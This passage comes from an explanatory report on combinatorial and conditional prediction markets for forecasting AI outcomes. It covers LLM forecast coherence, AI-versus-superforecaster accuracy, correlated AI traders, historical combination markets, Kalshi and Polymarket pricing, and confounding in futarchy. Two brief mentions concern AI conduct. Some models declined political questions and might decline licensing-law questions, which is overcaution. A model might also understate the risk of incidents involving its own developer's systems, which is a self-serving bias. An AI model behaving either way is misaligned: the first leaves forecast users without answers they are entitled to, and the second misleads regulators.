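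Questions about joint events made the contradictions worse. Adding 16 joint events to the 28 single events for a pair of stocks raised the profit an opponent could guarantee by betting against GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts by 0.0024, more than the model's average on single events. Part of this increase is automatic, because more events give the opponent more possible bets, so the researchers also compared sets of eight events, half of them joint. Profits were 0.0010 higher when the joint events added up exactly to one of the single events than when they were spread out. For two days of the same stock, the difference was 0.0021. A market on combinations would consist mainly of closely linked questions like these.

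The wording and grouping of questions also mattered. These tests all used GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| All 14 events in one query | Almost eliminated |
| An event and its opposite in one query | Lower |
| Two loosely related events in one query | Higher |
| Average of five answers | Slightly lower |
| Past frequencies added | Lower |
| Forecasting instructions added | Much higher |
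| Company name and a news headline added | Much higher |
| Irrelevant remark added | Usually higher, up to about tenfold |

Averaging helped little because the contradictions were mostly stable rather than random, with 95% of the answers identical in all five runs. The most harmful remarks were a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and a comment that the user felt optimistic, but even mentioning a morning coffee had an effect. The result for headlines is worrying for AI questions because models can hardly answer them well without recent news. Incoherence was also three to four times higher for returns two, five or ten years away.

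Asking about all the events together is the most promising remedy. Forty events have too many combinations for one query, but a sponsor could ask about the events in one cluster of a dependency network at a time. The answers for neighboring clusters might still give inconsistent probabilities for the events they share, and the sponsor would have to correct the inconsistencies.

### Conditional questions

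Paleka and colleagues tested conditional forecasts directly, but on models from 2024 such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. In one check, the probability of the first event times the probability of the second given the first had to equal the probability of both. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 41% of question sets drawn from forecasting platforms and 66% of those drawn from news articles. Models that did better on it were also more accurate, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 between inconsistency and Brier score. These failure rates are now out of date. Andrews and Sarkar show that much newer models still contradict themselves on simple questions about a single stock, but they tested joint events only on GPT-OSS-120B and didn't ask any model for the probability of one event given another.

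Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that generated related questions, corrected GPT-4o-mini's answers to make them consistent, and returned the corrected answer to the original question. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably more accurate. The dominance theorem covers only the total score, so this result doesn't conflict with it.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). They took forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search and trained a small language model to read the reasoning behind related answers and reconcile them. The table shows results on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated test of AI forecasters. Contradictions in the table are answers that should add up to 1 but don't.

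| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Projection alone | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

Without the reasoning, the trained model's improvement fell to 2.7%, about the same as projection's. Suppose a model gives a milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2027 but only 40% by 2028. Projection changes both to 45%, but the reasoning might show that the first forecast overlooked a delay. The method covers opposites, mutually exclusive answers and nested events such as successive deadlines, but not yet conditional forecasts.

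### How accurate are they now?

The best AI systems now forecast single questions about as well as the best people. Early in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead on ForecastBench and projected that AI would catch up in November. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' results come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new round for the fall.

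More recent comparisons with people show similar results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead was 20 points.

ForecastBench's market questions are weaker evidence of how well AI forecasters would do on new combinations of AI outcomes, because entrants see the current market price and most such combinations have no price to copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August did worse than the price they were given, and that none beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

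Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, hid market prices from the models and let them search only for material published before July 1, 2026. On 54 questions with a Polymarket price, six of eight models did about as well as the market, and the best three did slightly better. Without search, all eight did worse than the market. Later information can leak into such tests, and *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to distrust claims of parity based on past questions. In this test, though, models that could search only an archive saved before the cutoff still got about four fifths of the improvement from search. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some political questions, so they might also decline questions about a licensing law.

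These tests mostly cover single events. A model could forecast both the milestone and the incident accurately and still be badly wrong about the link between them.

### Models as traders

Traders also need to learn from prices. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave each of three AI agents private information that together determined the answer to a yes/no question, and had them trade with an automated market maker. The median market probability of the correct answer was almost 1 in the two easiest versions, 0.73 in the third, and 0.50, no better than chance, in the hardest, where agents had to reason through several layers of what the others knew. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro later did better on the first three versions but not on the hardest. Stronger models have since come out, so this limit may no longer hold.

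Evidence from real markets is less systematic. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), models trade real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, using tools to do research and store their beliefs and plans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* accepts reports of large trading profits, but these are anecdotes, and profits on popular markets wouldn't show that models can price unusual combinations. Wang and colleagues note that making money from forecasts is harder than matching the market's accuracy.

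### Ten copies of one opinion

A sponsor could fill a market with AI traders and still get very little independent information. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of 0.70 between copies of Llama 3.1 8B trading in an LMSR market. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1/0.70 = 1.43. The ten-agent market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent working alone.

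Much of the correlation came from preference optimization, which trains models to give answers people prefer. In one comparison with 70-billion-parameter models, this step raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. Mixing different models reduced it to 0.40, so ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. But these were small or older models answering trivia questions chosen to expose common misconceptions, which may exaggerate how often they share errors.

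But studies of forecasting also find shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' errors. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (the paper gives 1.3). *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models made highly correlated forecasts on Metaculus questions. The best groups combined accurate models with different errors. Grok 4 was especially useful because its forecasts were less like the others'.

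More runs remove random variation but not shared mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found this when 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. Random variation between copies was almost uncorrelated, but different models tended to be wrong about the same items in the same direction. Search doesn't necessarily help, because models may read the same mistaken sources. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which every published forecast overestimated a film's opening, and the models followed them. Forecasts of AI milestones could fail the same way if everyone relies on the same few published timelines.

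Shared errors are particularly harmful in a joint LMSR because ten copies of a model with the same forecasts move prices as far as one trader with ten times the money, even though the extra copies add almost no information. A sponsor should therefore limit the total budget for each family of models, not just for each account.

### Setting the opening prices

A sponsor who can query a model directly has little reason to pay it for trading. Suppose the three-event market opens with all eight states equally likely and b = 100, and a model assigns the running example's probabilities. Its expected profit from moving the market to those probabilities, if they are right, is 34 units. The sponsor could instead ask several different models for the eight probabilities, combine their answers into one coherent table and open the market at those prices. The subsidy would then go to people, or other models,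 whose trades add information the first models lacked.

This would inexpensively provide prices for thousands of combinations, but those starting prices would reflect the models' biases. Developers have an interest in forecasts about their own products, and a model might understate the risk of incidents involving its developer's systems. Neither coherence study tests for this. The closest evidence is that GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the user mentioned having 10% of their savings in the company. Coherence checks couldn't reveal a consistent bias anyway, because a model can understate every incident probability without contradicting itself.

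It would help to compare models from different developers and to score their forecasts of incidents once the outcomes are known. Traders could also correct the prices, but the LMSR pays them little to do so for rare events.

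## How well have markets on combinations worked?

A few hundred people in research markets have produced sensible joint forecasts, but it is hard to tell how much their bets on combinations contributed. Most of these markets used play money, and only one was about technology. Commercial exchanges now handle far more combination trades, for real money and mostly on sport, but their prices are often poor estimates of probability.

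### In the laboratory

*An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) compared six ways to get a joint forecast from a small group. Two were markets on combinations, one with an automated market maker and one that collected orders and matched them all at once. The other four were ordinary markets on single variables, individual reports rewarded by a scoring rule, and two methods of merging those reports. In the easier version, three people forecast three yes/no variables, and in the harder one, six people forecast eight, which have 256 joint states.

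A full joint forecast takes seven estimates in the easier version and 255 in the harder one, or about 2 and 43 per person. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2013), in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, argue that ordinary markets do badly when there are many estimates per person, because too few people trade on each one. Scoring rules, they argue, do badly when many people estimate the same thing, because somebody has to reconcile their answers. A market maker such as the LMSR should avoid both problems.

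In a laboratory, the experimenters decide how the variables depend on each other, so they can check prices against the correct joint distribution, which nobody can do for an election or an AI milestone. But 256 states are few enough for a computer to store easily, and an experiment with six people can't show whether traders would find the important links among hundreds of questions.

### Sports fans

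Yahoo used Predictalot to test whether the public would want to bet on combinations. The market offered hundreds of millions of possible predictions about the US college basketball tournament, such as that the names of the last four teams would all start with U (Pennock, 2010, *announcing Predictalot! (and we mean alot)*). A talk notice from NYU gives the World Cup example of Germany advancing further than both Brazil and France. Yahoo hoped to combine these bets into a probability for each of the trillions of ways a tournament could unfold.

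People placed more than 93,000 bets on the basketball tournament through Predictalot, so inventing combinations wasn't too difficult for them. Kroer and colleagues later replayed these bets to compare pricing methods, but they didn't test whether Predictalot's joint forecasts were better than a bookmaker's.

### An election with 437 traders

The best evidence on accuracy comes from WiseQ, a play-money market on the 2012 US elections. Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues describe it in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*. They ran it from September 16 to November 6, 2012, using their method of correcting contradictory prices between trades. Each player received 1,400 points and built predictions from menus, such as Democrats winning both Ohio and Virginia. The menus allowed millions of predictions about presidential, Senate and governors' races and monthly job figures.

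Of the 680 people who signed up, 437 made at least one trade. More than a third of them bet on a combination, and these bets made up about one purchase in six. Players bought 514 different contracts, 261 of which had only one buyer. An exchange that only matched traders with each other would have struggled to fill those orders.

Interest was very uneven. A single presidential race attracted 413 bettors, economic figures attracted 37, and combinations of presidential, Senate and governors' races attracted 12. A general market that added a few AI questions might likewise attract hardly anyone to bet on how those questions relate to other events.

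Dudík and colleagues used the logarithmic score to compare WiseQ with PredictWise, which combined polls, betting markets and a statistical model. They took a new reading every four hours.

| Forecasts | Number | WiseQ compared with PredictWise |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential race in each state and Washington, D.C. | 51 | Better for most of the period |
| Senate races | 33 | Slightly worse |
| Pairs of presidential races | 1,275 | Better, by a larger margin |

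PredictWise gave no forecasts for pairs of states, so Dudík and colleagues built them in two ways. One method treated the states as independent. The other ranked the states by a candidate's chances and assumed that the candidate would win a state only if they also won every state ranked above it. If Obama had a 55% chance in one state and 40% in another, his chance of winning both would be 22% under independence and 40%, the Fréchet upper bound, under the ranking rule. The ranking rule was consistently more accurate, as one would expect if states tend to swing together.

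WiseQ did better than both, but its opening prices may explain part of this. When someone first asked about a pair of states, the program set the probability of a Republican win in both, A and B, to

(1 − ρ) × P(A) × P(B) + ρ × min(P(A), P(B)),

where the sponsor chose ρ between 0 and 1. Independence is the case ρ = 0 and the ranking rule is ρ = 1. A sensible value in between could beat both without a single bet on a pair. Even if all 514 contracts had been bets on two states, 761 of the 1,275 pairs would have had no direct bet. A fairer test would apply the same formula to PredictWise's numbers.

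All the pairs also came from one election. A forecaster who correctly leaned towards Obama nationally gained on most of them at once, so the result is closer to one independent observation than to 1,275.

Some evidence suggests that combination bets helped. Players with above-median returns spent a larger share of their points on combinations than the others did, although the pattern was weak. More clearly, the best players spent more on Senate and governors' races, where the opening prices were least accurate. Average daily profits fell to about zero by October 10, which suggests players had corrected the most obvious errors by then.

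WiseQ could also answer conditional questions. These were its forecasts on October 4, the morning after the first presidential debate.

| Condition | Chance that Romney becomes president |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Romney wins Ohio | 41% |
| Romney wins Florida | 32% |
| Romney wins Virginia | 31% |

The forecasts are also reasonably consistent with each other. Obama's chance of the presidency was just over 90% if he won Ohio, 95% if he won Florida and 92% if he won Virginia. Together with the table, these figures imply that Romney would win about 1.06 of the three states on average. WiseQ's separate forecast of that number was 1.07.

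Obama won all three states and the presidency, so nobody can score the forecasts in the last three rows. Scoring conditional forecasts like these takes many elections, or many questions whose conditions come true.

### DAGGRE and SciCast

Hanson and his colleagues at George Mason University ran two longer markets with dependency networks. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for both. The first, DAGGRE, covered world events and ran from September 2011 to May 2013. Hanson and colleagues report that it had about 300 users a month and 100 questions at a time. The project paid its users about $3,000 a month, regardless of their accuracy.

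DAGGRE had its full combination features for only the last part of that period. In *Announcing*, the Overcoming Bias post that introduced DAGGRE's successor, SciCast, Hanson recalls announcing those features a year earlier. SciCast was due to open in November 2013.

SciCast covered science and technology. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* describes the goal as conditional forecasts for about 1,000 events a year from about 10,000 experts. IARPA planned to score the forecasts against actual events and against other forecasting methods.

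SciCast reached the target for users but not for activity. Laskey and colleagues count more than 10,000 users and about 800 questions, but only about 200 forecasts a day, or one per question every four days. The 800 questions form 319,600 pairs. At that rate, making one forecast on each pair would have taken more than four years, even if no forecast repeated a pair, but IARPA had planned a two-year program.

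Small payments for taking part produced large spikes in activity, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. From November 2014, the project tried paying for accuracy, with $2,250 in Amazon credit for each of the top 15 participants and $225 for each of the next 135, a total of $64,125 for four months. An AI market that relied on volunteers would probably need similar payments to get forecasts on its less exciting questions.

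These activity figures don't separate conditional forecasts from ordinary ones, so they don't show how much people used the links. They also don't show whether the links made SciCast more accurate. George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts science and technology events and innovations* (2014) gives the example of linking honeybee losses to cherry production. If forecasters raised their estimate of bee losses, SciCast automatically lowered its estimate of the cherry harvest. This adjustment helps if the link is right, but if the link is wrong, good information about bees makes the cherry forecast worse. Researchers could measure the net effect by replaying the same forecasts with and without the links and scoring both versions.

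SciCast was the only one of these research markets devoted to technology. Hanson and colleagues gave the arrival of a 1,000-qubit quantum computer as an example question. George Mason University lists computational sciences, information systems and engineered technologies among SciCast's topics, but not AI as a topic of its own. These markets therefore provide little direct evidence about combinations of AI outcomes. According to Wikipedia, SciCast was on hiatus by January 2016 after losing its main IARPA funding.

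### Combination contracts on Kalshi

Combination contracts became a large business in 2026. On the first full football weekend in September, they made up 61% of Kalshi's volume. Moshrefi and colleagues counted 11.4 million combination trades on Kalshi in one September week. SciCast received about 200 forecasts a day, or about 1,400 a week.

Kalshi handles combinations by request for quote. A trader asks for a price, and professional market makers answer with prices from their private models. Combinations in Rana and colleagues' sample received 4.5 quotes on average.

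This system doesn't need a separate order book for every combination, but the quotes don't have to fit a single joint distribution. Rana and colleagues, who propose an automated alternative, argue that the system can't offer wide choice, informative prices and controlled losses all at once. Cautious market makers quote high prices to protect themselves from better-informed traders, which makes the prices poor forecasts. Admitting more market makers improves the supply of quotes but brings in firms with less capital to cover losses. Limiting the available combinations makes the risk easier to manage but reduces the number of questions people can ask.

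They measured the gap between buying and selling prices in markets of similar size, with between 1,000 and 2,000 contracts outstanding.

| Events in the contract | Markets | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 5.1 cents |
| 2 | 43 | 24.3 cents |
| 3 | 58 | 22.2 cents |
| 4 | 56 | 14.7 cents |
| 5 or more | 392 | 8.6 cents |

The gap between buying and selling prices averaged 11.9 cents across all combinations, but it was widest for pairs, whose prices are needed for conditional forecasts. Longer combinations had narrower gaps, probably because their prices are lower. A gap of 8.6 cents is still large when five independent events with even odds are worth only about 3 cents together. Competition hardly helped, since taking the best buying and selling prices from different market makers narrowed the average gap by only 0.2 cents.

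Rana and colleagues' data on combinations all come from sport. They note that markets on public policy, local politics and the economy often have very little trading even for single events. Market makers can use years of results to estimate how basketball outcomes are related, but they have no comparable record for estimating how an AI capability milestone and a licensing law are related.

### Are the quotes joint probabilities?

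To test this, Rana and colleagues requested quotes for 33 pairs, each combining an NBA contract with a professional tennis contract. The two events should be close to independent, so the fair price is roughly the product of the two prices. All 33 quotes were higher than that, by a median of 9.8 cents. Thirteen were also higher than the price of the cheaper contract, which violates the Fréchet bound. The table shows six of the 33, in cents.

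| First event | Second event | Product | Fréchet limit | Quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 42 | 34.4 | 42 | 35 |
| 72 | 82 | 59.0 | 72 | 63 |
| 29 | 17 | 4.9 | 17 | 6 |
| 72 | 41 | 29.5 | 41 | 50 |
| 82 | 37 | 30.3 | 37 | 79 |
| 82 | 14 | 11.5 | 14 | 80 |

The first three quotes look like a fair price plus a modest markup. The last one makes no sense as a probability, since a buyer could pay 14 cents for a contract that pays out in more situations.

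However, these are the prices at which market makers would sell, and a seller can ask for any amount. The Fréchet bound limits probabilities, not asking prices. An asking price of 80 cents allows a certain profit (arbitrage) only if a market maker will also buy the combination for more than 14 cents, the cost of one of its parts.

The average gap for pairs was 24.3 cents. If each buying price had been that far below the quote, five of the 13 would still have exceeded the price of the cheaper event and passed this stricter test. Markup alone could explain the other eight. This is only a rough illustration, because the gap for these particular pairs may have been wider.

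Outdated prices for the single events are another possible explanation. A tennis contract could jump from 14 cents to 90 during a match, and a quote based on the new price would then seem to break the bound. But outdated prices can't fully explain the quotes if they all came at the same time. The 14-cent contract appeared in three pairs, with basketball contracts at 82, 72 and 29 cents, and the quotes for the pairs were 80, 30 and 24 cents. If the events are independent and there is no markup, these quotes imply tennis probabilities of 98%, 42% and 83%. Either the markups varied widely or the market makers quoted at different moments.

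The sample is also small. Its 33 pairs come from combining three contracts with eleven others, so one badly priced contract can produce three violations. For four of the eleven, all the quotes were within about 5 cents of the product.

### Recovering a forecast from a quote

A markup can badly distort a conditional forecast. Suppose a market maker adds 5 cents to the price of every combination in the running example. The contract on both the capability milestone and an incident ("M and I") then costs 0.25 instead of 0.20. Dividing by the milestone's price of 0.50 gives a conditional probability of 50%, when the true figure is 40%. If the milestone had a 2% chance and the true conditional probability were still 40%, the same markup would give 290%.

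Requesting a second quote, for the milestone without an incident, can help. That quote would be 0.35 instead of 0.30, so the two quotes add up to 0.60. They should add up to 0.50, the price of the milestone, so the total markup is 0.10. Subtracting half of the markup from each quote restores the correct probabilities. Rana and colleagues use a similar cancellation to clean their data, but the cancellation is exact only if the seller adds the same number of cents to each price.

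If the market maker also offers to buy, the two prices give a range. With a gap of 24 cents centered on 0.20, a trader could buy "M and I" at 0.32 or sell it at 0.08. The conditional forecast could be anywhere from 16% to 64%, a range too wide to be much use to a regulator.

### Arbitrage on Polymarket

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* estimates that traders on Polymarket made $39.6 million from arbitrage on contradictory prices. It covers markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025, with 17,218 yes/no questions and about 86 million trades. The table divides the $39.6 million by type, although the published parts add up to about $0.1 million more.

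| Where prices disagreed | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on one question | $10.6 million |
| Several answers to one question | $29.0 million |
| Two linked markets | $0.095 million |

In the simplest case, a trader buys both "yes" and "no" when together they cost less than $1. With several answers, the most profitable method was to buy "no" on all of them, which earned $17.3 million. Suppose an AI milestone has three possible dates, exactly one of which must be right, and their "yes" prices are $0.40, $0.35 and $0.30. The three "no" contracts cost $0.60 + $0.65 + $0.70 = $1.95. Two of them will pay $1 each, so the trader makes $0.05.

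Ten accounts made $8.2 million of the total, and the most successful one made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions. These accounts appear to be run by programs that continuously search for simple contradictions.

The total is an estimate, because the researchers treated each person's trades within about an hour as one opportunity. Someone who bought "yes" at 0.40, then bought "no" at 0.50 after the price moved, would count as an arbitrageur even if the two prices were never available together. Traders also took some risk, because one of their orders could fail after another had gone through.

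Trading across linked markets produced only about 0.2% of the total profits. To find these markets, the researchers sorted all markets into seven topics and compared only pairs with the same topic and end date. They reduced each market to its four most traded answers plus "anything else". A DeepSeek language model then listed which combinations of answers could occur in each pair, and a program looked for answers in the two markets that had to come true together.

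Most of the candidates were false alarms. Among 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US election, the model flagged 1,576 as dependent. The program kept 374 of these, and the researchers confirmed only 13 by hand. The model's answers for another 4,727 pairs failed basic checks, so the search may have missed some links. Newer models would probably do better. Among 2,267 pairs outside the main election group, none qualified.

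The researchers found arbitrage profits in five of the 13 pairs. The largest, about $60,000, came from a pair of markets, one on the Republican margin in the presidential election and one on which party would control the presidency and Congress. Arbitrage opportunities between linked markets mostly appeared when trading was thin, and were typically worth no more than about $100.

The low figure doesn't mean that prices in different markets usually agreed, because the study counted two markets as linked only if a set of answers in one had to come true exactly when a set in the other did. It therefore excluded a pair of markets on the number of named storms, although "more than 25" can't happen without "more than 14". Many AI questions have this one-way relationship. If a milestone arrives by the end of 2027, it has also arrived by the end of 2028, but the reverse doesn't follow. The study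 would have skipped such a pair anyway, because the two markets end on different dates.

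## Does a conditional price say what would happen if someone acted?

In the running example, a serious AI incident (I) has a 50% chance if the licensing law (L) passes and a 14% chance if it doesn't. These chances differ because an incident makes the law more likely to pass, while the law has no effect on incidents. Both prices are right, but they don't help a legislator decide how to vote. A legislator who read them as the effect of the law would wrongly conclude that licensing more than triples the risk.

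P(I given L) is the chance of an incident in the worlds where the law passes. The legislator needs the chance of an incident if they make it pass, which statisticians write as P(I given do(L)). The blogger Dynomight illustrates the difference with vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials, which remove these differences, suggest that taking vitamin D might reduce the risk a little.

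### A law that halves the risk

If the vote on the law comes before the period the incident question covers, the incident can't cause the law. Suppose people trade in January 2027, the legislature votes in the fall, and the incident question covers 2028. Over the summer there is a 50% chance of warning signs, such as near misses at AI companies. The law has a 90% chance of passing if they appear and a 10% chance if they don't. In both cases, the law would halve the risk of an incident.

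| Warning signs | Law | Probability | Chance of an incident | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.45 | 20% | 0.0900 |
| yes | no | 0.05 | 40% | 0.0200 |
| no | yes | 0.05 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| no | no | 0.45 | 10% | 0.0450 |

In January, the fair price of an incident given the law is 0.0925/0.5, or 18.5%. Given no law, it is 0.065/0.5, or 13%. But if the legislature passed the law whether or not warning signs appeared, the risk would be the average of 20% and 5%, which is 12.5%. If it rejected the law regardless, the risk would be 25%.

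The warning signs are a confounder, meaning they affect both the decision and the outcome. Laws mostly pass in dangerous worlds, and here the extra danger outweighs the law's benefit. No trader has made a mistake, so more trading won't correct the prices.

### Hanson's decision markets

In 1999, Hanson proposed using conditional prices to advise decisions. A company's board could compare the expected share price if it fires the chief executive with the expected price if it doesn't, and refund the bets on the option it rejects. He later called the political version futarchy. Under futarchy, voters choose a measure of national welfare, and a policy passes if the markets predict that it will raise it. The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a society that uses this system and makes the wrong choice in a US presidential election because of confounding.

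Hanson had already listed "decision selection bias" as a potential problem in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*. He explains in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias occurs only if traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone uses that information to decide, as in the example. If people traded the day before the vote, they would know whether the warning signs had appeared. They would price an incident at 20% with the law and 40% without it if the signs had appeared, and at 5% and 10% if they had not. Either pair of prices would show that the law halves the risk.

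He therefore advises decision makers to announce in advance when they will decide and to let people with inside knowledge trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would open a new market before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also argues that the bias rarely reverses the ranking of the options. He gives a case in which conditional prices favor keeping a chief executive whom the board should dismiss. But he assumes that the board knows exactly what the shares would be worth either way, and he picks the worst correlation between the two values. Most other correlations cause no reversal. The AI law example doesn't need such carefully chosen assumptions, however, because legislatures routinely respond to visible danger.

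### The argument over two coins

The problem can remain even when the prices make the decision and nobody else's information affects the choice. Dynomight gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The market flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 for heads and refunds bets on the other coin.

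Coin B is slightly worse, but a bet on it can be worth more. If other traders discover that it always lands tails, its price falls and the buyer gets a refund. If they discover that it always lands heads, the buyer wins. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed which way coin B lands a day before the market closed. Until then, bettors priced B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted.

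Dynomight acknowledged that the prices were correct by the time the market closed, but described a second version that could end on any day, before or after the reveal. Its prices could still be wrong when the decision was made. Hanson agrees that both versions produce badly biased prices, but replies that in both, new information arrives between the price and the decision, which is the sequence he warns against. In the second version, he would give traders a daily choice between coin A, coin B and waiting.

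Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can fix the problem if the market cancels bets whenever the price ends below a cutoff. Suppose two experts agree about everything that happens when bets count, but disagree about what would happen in the canceled cases. Every bet has the same expected payout for both of them, so their bets can't reveal the disagreement. One reader objected that the bias shrinks for an option that is likely to win, because its buyers can't count on a refund. The prices might then be wrong for unlikely options but still identify the best one. That argument applies only if the prices control the decision, and they wouldn't for a national AI law.

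Neither side wants to abandon conditional markets. Dynomight would like more of them, but would treat their prices as skeptically as observational statistics.

### Traders who gain from a bad decision

Basing decisions on the prices also gives traders an incentive to distort them. Suppose a regulator will adopt whichever of two safety rules has the higher price for a year without a serious incident. Rule A stands at 0.60 and rule B at 0.80, in separate LMSR markets with b = 100. A trader knows that the correct probabilities are 0.70 and 0.80. Correcting A's price would earn the trader 2.2 units on average if the regulator chose A, but the regulator will choose B and refund the bet.

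The trader can do better by also betting against B until its price falls to 0.65. The regulator then adopts A, refunds the bet on B and pays the trader for improving A's forecast. The trader expects to make 2.2 units, while the chance of an incident rises from 20% to 30%.

Othman and Sandholm were the first to formalize this problem. They showed that if a decision maker always picks the best-looking option, no scoring rule gives a series of traders the right incentives, although one can give a single expert an incentive to name the best option honestly. Brown and McCormick point out that even a trader with no stake in the outcome of the decision can profit from a bad decision.

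In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) proved that strict incentives for honesty are possible only if every option has some chance of being chosen. They divide each payment by the probability that the option it concerns is chosen. Suppose the regulator adopts the favorite with 95% probability and the other rule with 5%. Payments on the less likely rule are 20 times as large, so the expected payment for correcting A is 0.05 × 20 × 2.2 = 2.2 units, the same as if the regulator were certain to adopt it.

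| What the trader does | Expected profit if the regulator follows the prices | Expected profit with random choice and scaled payments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct A | 0 | +2.2 |
| Correct A and lower B to 0.65 | +2.2 | −3.3 |

The trader now loses 5.4 units on average by lowering B. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that traders don't need to know how prices affect the decision, as long as they trust that every option has a chance of being chosen.

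The same scaling removes confounding if the decision maker correctly states the chance of each decision. In the law example, payments on bets conditional on the law would be 1/0.9 times the usual amount after warning signs and 1/0.1 times the usual amount without them. The dangerous and calm worlds would then count equally, and the price of an incident given the law would be 12.5%.

This method is expensive. If the draw picks rule A, the sponsor could lose about 1,830 units on that market instead of 92, and the trader must deposit 575 units instead of 29 to correct its price. If rule A had only a 1% chance of being picked, the sponsor's possible loss would rise to about 9,160 units, and Chen and colleagues show that this loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The regulator must also sometimes adopt the rule it expects to be worse, an inefficiency that *Proxy Forecasting to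 Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid.

### Betting on a lottery

*No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* suggests a rarer lottery, held 0.1% of the time, in which decision makers choose at random and the bets count. The rest of the time, the market cancels all bets and decision makers can use the prices as they like. In the law example, a coin toss would make the law equally likely with or without warning signs, so the conditional prices would be 12.5% and 25%.

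The sponsor would have to offer about 1,000 times the usual subsidy to make such bets worth researching, but could do this cheaply by running 1,000 markets and letting only one count. Commenters objected that traders would tie up money in markets that nearly always refund it, and that manipulators would rarely lose their stakes. The post's author replied that the larger subsidy would attract larger bets against manipulators. That seems plausible only if honest traders can use the same deposit in many markets.

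Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that would otherwise pass. In the example, this raises the price of an incident without the law only from 13% to 14.1%, because most rejections still happen in calm worlds. A separate bet that counts only when the law is rejected at random works much better. That bet would trade at 37%, compared with 18.5% for the bet that counts when the law takes effect, which correctly shows that the law halves the risk in the worlds where legislators want it.

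### Trials in blockchain organizations

In 2025, the blockchain network Optimism let a play-money market and its usual Grants Council each choose five of the same 22 projects for grants meant to increase deposits across a group of linked networks. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades. The market and the council agreed on two projects. The market's choices gained about $32.5 million more in total deposits than the council's, mainly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point below its cutoff. The market picked the two best performers and also the worst.

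The market's forecasts of total growth were about $200 million too high. It also ranked projects by predicted growth rather than by how much the grant would add, so a project that would have grown without the grant could win. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that the apparent effect of the grants was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each project's earlier trend. In the discussion of the first report, a council member complained that the council had too little information to be a fair comparison and suggested comparing the market with random selection.

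In July 2025, the Uniswap Foundation had people trade on four lending projects' deposits with and without a $100,000 grant, and the project with the largest difference received the grant. According to Geer's *Case Study* (2025), 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000. The winner, Morpho, averaged $207 million in deposits over 30 days, 11.8% above expectations. But nobody can observe how Morpho would have done without the grant, so this doesn't show that it was the right choice. Insiders had more influence than the foundation expected, and it now wants to limit that influence. Hanson would instead encourage insiders to trade.

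MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, has run more of these markets than either. Coinlive counts 62 across nine organizations since November 2023. The markets compare a token's price if a proposal passes with its price if the proposal fails. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how proposers can raise the price if the proposal passes without creating matching value, and concludes that these systems still need human reviewers. An AI company that proposed its own safety rule might have a similar opportunity.

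### AI laws, releases and pauses

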